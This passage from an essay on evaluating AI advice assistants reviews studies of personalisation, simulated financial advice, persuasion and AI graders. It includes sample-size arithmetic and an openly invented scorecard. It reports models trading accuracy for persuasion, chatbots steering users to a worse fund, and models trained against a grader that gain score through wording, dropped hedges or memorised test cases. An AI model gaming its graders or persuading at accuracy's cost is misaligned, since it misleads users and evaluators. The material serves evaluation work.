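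The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. If half the owners lost 10% and half gained 15%, the average gain would be 2.5%, which is hard to detect when profits vary so much from month to month.

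The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the researchers attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out. That explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because the trial randomised access to the assistant but not which suggestions the owners followed. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who graded only the assistant's answers would have missed the harm.

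### Using an assistant for days or weeks

Many people return to the same assistant, which may remember what they said before. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI model on five consecutive days. For one group, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a survey, and for a third, it received no information about them.

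Personalisation had little effect on most of the main outcomes, including how close people felt to the model and whether they regretted sharing information. It also didn't change how many impossible suggestions people accepted in a task at the end. After the first day, people with personalised models reported being 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to take the advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may be put off if a model seems to have too much information about them too soon. But the memory group's model had no stored information to use on the first day, so the instructions to personalise may have caused the difference.

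Luettgau and colleagues found the opposite effect when they gave the model personal details, but they asked people weeks later what they had done. The studies also used different models and instructions, so they don't show whether personalisation generally makes people follow advice.

People in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice over the five days. Akbulut and colleagues had no group without AI, so they can't show that using it caused the decline. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by randomly assigning 1,400 US adults either to no AI or to 12 advice sessions over three weeks with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI. Comparing the sycophantic AI with the neutral one separates the effect of sycophancy from the effect of using AI at all.

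Participants also drop out of long trials. In the three AI groups, 15.7% did not finish every session, and 10% of the group without AI did not finish the before-and-after surveys. If people who found the AI unhelpful were more likely to leave, the results from those who remained would make it look better than it was. The evaluator should therefore ask everyone to complete the final survey, including people who stopped using the assistant, and analyze them in their original groups.

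### Simulating a lifetime of financial advice

A trial would take forty years to show whether retirement advice worked, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used a simulation in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 Americans to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then created 1,000 virtual people who start work at 22, retire at 65 and may live to 90.

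For each year of a virtual person's life, the simulation picks a request written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the virtual person's own. GPT-5.2 gives advice, and a smaller model turns it into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then draws that year's investment returns and changes in pay or employment, and puts the updated figures into the next request.

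Nearly all the virtual people who followed the advice had over 10,000 dollars by age 30, and they typically had more than a million by retirement. According to *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), an article from Stanford's business school, about 40% of the people who wrote the requests had less than 10,000 dollars. But the advice also told people to cut spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings, and to spend too little in retirement.

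Small differences in advice also added up, leaving average wealth at 60 about 5% higher when the requests came from men than when they came from women. About two thirds of the gap in recommended holdings of diversified shares came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one third came from the model giving different advice when the same request carried a different gender label.

These results depend on several assumptions. The virtual people follow the advice exactly every year, which real savers don't. They can't borrow, although "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the real requests. Their investments follow patterns estimated from past US returns. The model starts afresh each year, while a real assistant might remember earlier plans.

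The simulation also assumes that the smaller model interprets the advice correctly, but it may have misread the advice in the researchers' own example. GPT-5.2 advised a 26-year-old to invest 15 to 25% of gross pay and to put 300 to 600 dollars a month into an account for fun. The smaller model recorded 17,845 dollars of saving for the year, including 5,400 dollars in bonds. The bond figure equals twelve months of fun money at 450 dollars, the middle of the range, so the model seems to have counted money meant for spending as savings. Without that money, the total would be 12,445 dollars, about 30% less. One example isn't enough to tell how common such mistakes are, but an evaluator should have people check a sample of the conversions.

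In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. An AI then recommended either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio, chosen at random, and participants could revise their own. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. For example, if the aggressive portfolio had 50 percentage points more in risky products, people who saw it would end up with about 18 points more in those products than people who saw the cautious one.

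The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their expected return relative to risk. People received a single recommendation about a hypothetical pension, so the 37% figure shouldn't be used directly in a lifetime simulation. But Choukhmane and colleagues could rerun their simulation with people who move only part of the way towards the advice, and see how much of the million dollars remains.

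### How many people a trial needs

A trial needs enough people to distinguish the effect of the advice from chance differences between groups. Suppose there are two groups of n people, and we measure the effect d in standard deviations of the outcome. The difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, d must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The 1.96 is the cut-off for significance, and the 0.84 keeps the result above the cut-off 80% of the time. So

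d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Effect in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 174 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |

An effect of 0.2 is roughly the difference between 50% and 60% of people solving their problem. A trial with 100 people per group would miss it about seven times in ten. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many people, but very small effects may still matter for an assistant with a billion users.

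A large total number of participants can make a study look more precise than it is. Luettgau and colleagues put only about a ninth of their 2,302 participants in the hobby group, so their comparison of advice with hobbies is about as precise as one between two groups of 455.

Measuring people before they get advice can reduce the number of people a study needs. If the earlier measurement has a correlation of r with the outcome, an evaluator who takes it into account needs only 1 − r² times as many people. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people's first preference accounted for about 69% of the variation in their final donations, so comparing the AI and human advisors this way required less than a third as many people.

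When few people use the advice, a trial needs more participants to detect its effect. If the advice improves an outcome by 0.2 standard deviations among those who use it, but only 17% do, the average effect of the offer is 0.034 standard deviations. The trial then needs about 13,600 people per group, instead of the 390 it would need if everyone used the advice. Chen and colleagues could use a smaller sample because the effect on users was so large.

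Comparing effects between subgroups also takes more people. If half the businesses in a sample are strong and half are weak, testing whether advice helps the strong ones more takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would require about 1,570 owners with the assistant and 1,570 without, unless earlier sales records account for much of the variation. The study in Otis and colleagues' draft had 640 owners, so a larger trial should check its result before anyone uses it to decide which businesses should get an assistant.

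## Telling good advice from persuasive advice in one evaluation

Most evaluators can't run a trial with thousands of people for every new version of an assistant, so they mostly rely on cheaper measures, such as an AI grader's score. That score may be higher for persuasive wording as well as for good advice. An evaluator can check for this by editing answers in known ways and seeing how the score changes.

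### Testing a measure before trusting it

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a headache. The assistant says paracetamol should help and warns against ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. The evaluator edits this answer in several ways and scores each version.

| Edit | Score for substance | Score for clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Paste in a second copy of the answer | Same | Lower |
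| Add sympathy about the headache | Same | Same |
| Move the ibuprofen warning from the last line to the first | Same | Higher |
| Change "should help" to "will certainly help" | Lower | Same |
| Recommend ibuprofen instead | Much lower | Same |

Clarity deserves credit because people can't follow a warning they miss. If 60% of people who read the original can say afterward that they should avoid ibuprofen, and 85% of those who read the rewrite can, the change of style has made the advice more useful. Scoring clarity separately from substance gives credit for that improvement without letting good style hide bad advice.

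The harmful edits matter as much as the harmless ones, because a grader that gave every answer 7 out of 10 would ignore errors as well as flattery. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran both kinds of test on seven AI graders, which judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Three people checked which edits changed what a claim said. Changes of format, tone or word order altered only 3% to 8% of verdicts. Edits that made a claim overreach should always have altered the verdict, but did so only about 32% of the time. The graders were worst at detecting added certainty, changing their verdict after 21% of edits that removed a hedge, compared with 44.5% of edits that extended a claim to a new subject.

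The evaluator should report the two results separately, because a grader that never changes its score and one that reacts to every edit would both average 50%.

Language models can write the edited versions, but someone has to check them. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad 46 sentences, most of the human annotators thought the claim had changed in 67% of the padded versions, because the model had added phrases such as "as is well known". Rewording the instructions didn't solve this, but a program that rejected such phrases cut the figure to 11%. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested automated scoring systems by pasting in a second copy of the text, which adds length without adding claims. To check whether a rewrite has changed how certain a text sounds, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) has people and a model compare the rewrite with the original on a five-point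 scale. The model compares each pair in both orders.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests graders that choose between two answers by lengthening only the worse answer, by about half, without adding facts. If the grader then switches to the worse answer, length has outweighed quality. Human raters need the same tests. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that they sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and so missed errors.

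The evaluator should also compare a polished wrong answer with a plain correct one. Suppose the plain correct answer scores 7.0, a polished version scores 7.9, and the polished version with a dangerous error scores 7.4. The error lowered the polished version's score, but the dangerous answer still scores higher than the plain correct one.

### When persuasion costs accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes models persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group. An AI model checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. In a sample, its ratings correlated at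 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that another model predicted would persuade best | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

The first change was large relative to the original effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues estimated at 7.3 points in the published version. Models persuaded people most when told to use facts and evidence, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

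Persuasion rose with the number of claims a model made, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

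In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders they outperformed, so a persuasive model doesn't have to be less accurate. But listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, so uptake measured straight after a conversation can greatly overstate any lasting change.

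People asking about a pension probably can't check twenty claims in a conversation either, so persuasive but unreliable detail is likely to be a problem in ordinary advice too. The loss in accuracy may differ in size, because these models had to defend a position chosen for them, while an advisor can recommend whatever the evidence supports. The researchers also measured only whether the claims were accurate, not whether the political position was right.

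### Advice to choose the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a working paper from the University of Bayreuth, studied a choice with an objectively wrong answer. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests x units each period, the payout is proportional to

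(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

With 45 units, this is 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 for A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 for B, so A is better. With 100 units, it is 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B, so B is better. Both funds follow the same index, so the worse one pays less whatever the market does, and no attitude to risk could justify choosing it.

Some participants first consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. Others got advice from another participant, who earned a commission if the person they advised chose a particular fund. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with advice.

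| Advisor | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Participants with the bank's chatbot knew that the bank could gain from their choice, but this made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence.

We can estimate the chatbot's truth advantage if we assume that its advice put nobody off the fund it promoted. Good advice persuaded (87.2 − 63.7)/(100 − 63.7) = 65% of the people who would otherwise have chosen badly, and bad advice persuaded (63.7 − 34.4)/63.7 = 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen well. The truth advantage is the difference, about 19 percentage points, so people resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice.

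A test of the model's knowledge would have missed this problem, because the model identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trials when the researchers asked neutrally. User ratings would have been only a weak sign of it, since satisfaction averaged 4.08 out of 5 when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit but should not replace a comparison of the products.

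An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to promote a fund, so these figures don't estimate how often assistants mislead investors. The participants also chose only once, between invented products, with only a few pounds at stake. The results are most relevant to assistants run by companies with something to sell. ProMarket, an economics publication, reports experimental evidence that people who rely on conversational AI for shopping advice tend to spend more even when they don't get better products.

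The method is more widely useful than the percentages. An evaluator could offer an assistant two phone contracts that are identical except for the price, and count it as a serious error if the assistant recommends the more expensive one. Most personal decisions don't include an option that is so clearly worse. Staying in a job, for example, usually has some advantages over leaving it.

### A scorecard for two assistants

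Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 answers from each of two assistants, tests how users respond to right and wrong advice, and follows users for a month in a trial. The figures in this scorecard are invented. The last two columns show each result on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User rating (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.2 | 85 | 70 |
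| Uptake | 75% | 40% | 75 | 40 |
| Truth advantage | 10 points | 30 points | 10 | 30 |
| Interval score, relative to a simple forecast (lower is better) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 20 | 35 |
| Answers with a serious error | 4% | 1% | 96 | 99 |
| Users whose problem was solved | 51% | 58% | 51 | 58 |
| Average | | | 56.2 | 55.3 |

A wins on average although it loses on four of the six measures, including the two that matter most to users. One reason is that the average includes uptake, which is how often users follow the advice. Users followed A's advice 80% of the time when it was right and 70% of the time when it was wrong, and both raised A's average. Without uptake, B would win by 58.4 to 52.4.

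The conversion to points also hides A's errors. A makes four times as many serious errors as B, but this becomes a difference of 3 points because the evaluator scored the share of answers without one. Giving errors more weight helps less than we might expect. If errors have weight w and the other five measures share the rest equally, A's lead is

1.6(1 − w) − 3w = 1.6 − 4.6w

B scores higher only when w exceeds 35%. If the evaluator instead gave 100 points for no serious errors and 0 points for an error rate of 5% or more, A would get 20 points for errors and B 80. With equal weights, B would then win 52.2 to 43.5. The choice of scale can therefore matter as much as the choice of weights, and readers are less likely to notice it.

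An alternative is to set minimum requirements. The evaluator might require a serious error rate below 2% and require that at least 85% of an assistant's 90% ranges contain the true value. If A's ranges contain it 62% of the time and B's 88%, A fails both requirements, however popular it is. The evaluator can then compare the assistants that pass by how their users' decisions turned out. If none passes, none is ready for that use, even though one would still come first on an average score.

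Under a minimum requirement, an assistant with an error rate of 1.9% passes and one with 2.1% fails, though the difference may be due to chance. The evaluator can reduce this problem by testing enough answers. B's 10 errors in 1,000 answers give 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 1.7%, while one error in 100 answers would only give 95% confidence that it is below about 4.7%. An assistant could also pass by telling everyone to see a professional, so the evaluator needs a minimum for useful advice. The report should still include uptake, because B's users ignored 45% of its right advice and clearer explanations might help them.

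### Training against the score

A score becomes a less reliable guide to quality once developers train a model to raise it. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is one example. Another is the first row of the table from Hackenburg and colleagues, for which the researchers chose each reply from at least 12 candidates.

Suppose a developer generates 12 answers and keeps the one with the highest score from a grader whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with quality. The rest of the score reflects wording unrelated to quality, so its correlation with wording is 0.8 (because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1). If score, quality and wording are all normally distributed, the chosen answer's score will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Its quality will also be above the mean, but by only 0.6 × 1.63 = 0.98 standard deviations, while its wording will be 0.8 × 1.63 = 1.30 above.

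Training repeats this kind of selection many times, so it can also reinforce faults that the grader misses. For example, if a grader seldom notices a missing hedge, a model can drop its hedges with little effect on its score. Once easy improvements in quality run out, the model may raise its score mainly through wording, even if its advice becomes less accurate.

Keeping some test cases hidden from developers helps detect memorised answers. If an assistant scores 90% on public cases and 75% on equally difficult hidden ones, it has probably learned the public cases. Hidden cases gradually become less useful, because each time developers use the hidden score to choose between versions, they fit the model to those cases a little. Hidden cases also can't expose a flawed rubric. If the rubric rewards padding, a model that has learned to pad its answers will score well on the hidden cases too.

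Evaluators can make a rubric harder to exploit by rewording its criteria, changing the AI grader and adding criteria for newly discovered faults. Scores from the old and new rubrics aren't directly comparable, so evaluators should grade one fixed set of answers with both. Repeating the planted-error tests on the new model's answers is also worthwhile, because those answers may contain faults that the old ones didn't.

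Evaluators can run an occasional trial to check whether the score still predicts what happens to users. If a new version scores ten points higher but its users make no better decisions than users of the old one, evaluators should doubt the score, provided the trial was large enough to detect an improvement.

### What a small team can afford

A small team can start by testing its AI grader. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that generates edited answers for this purpose. Running eight tests on ten answers takes 80 calls to a model. None of the four graders tested in the paper was reliable on all four benchmarks. Graders were less reliable when scoring essays from 1 to 6 than when mostly giving yes-or-no verdicts, so a small team may do better with yes-or-no criteria. Ten answers can reveal only large faults,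 because a grader that passes all ten could still fail 26% of the time.

The team should also pay someone with relevant expertise to look for serious errors. If the expert reads 149 typical answers and finds none, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such answers contain a serious error, assuming the expert would have noticed them.

Testing users' responses costs more. Participants in the Bayreuth study earned an average of £4.46 for about 14 minutes, so 400 people would cost about £1,800 before the recruitment platform's fees. The team could assign 200 to each assistant, give half of each group right advice and half wrong advice, and make sure the advice always contradicted each participant's first answer. This design would detect the 20-point difference in truth advantage between A and B only about six times in ten.

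A trial would need about 790 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 51% and 58% of problems solved. That would cost about £7,000, plus the cost of contacting everyone again a month later. Many small teams will have to leave out this trial, and perhaps other tests.

| Test left out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Edited answers and planted errors | Whether a higher score means better advice or better wording |
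| Expert check for serious errors | Whether the AI grader overlooks dangerous mistakes |
| Ranges checked against true values | Whether users can rely on the assistant's stated confidence |
| Right and wrong advice given to users | Whether users can tell when to ignore the assistant |
| Live conversations | Whether the advice changes when users say what they want to hear |
| Hidden cases | Whether the assistant has learned the test |
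| Trial with a group that has no assistant | Whether using the assistant leaves people better off |
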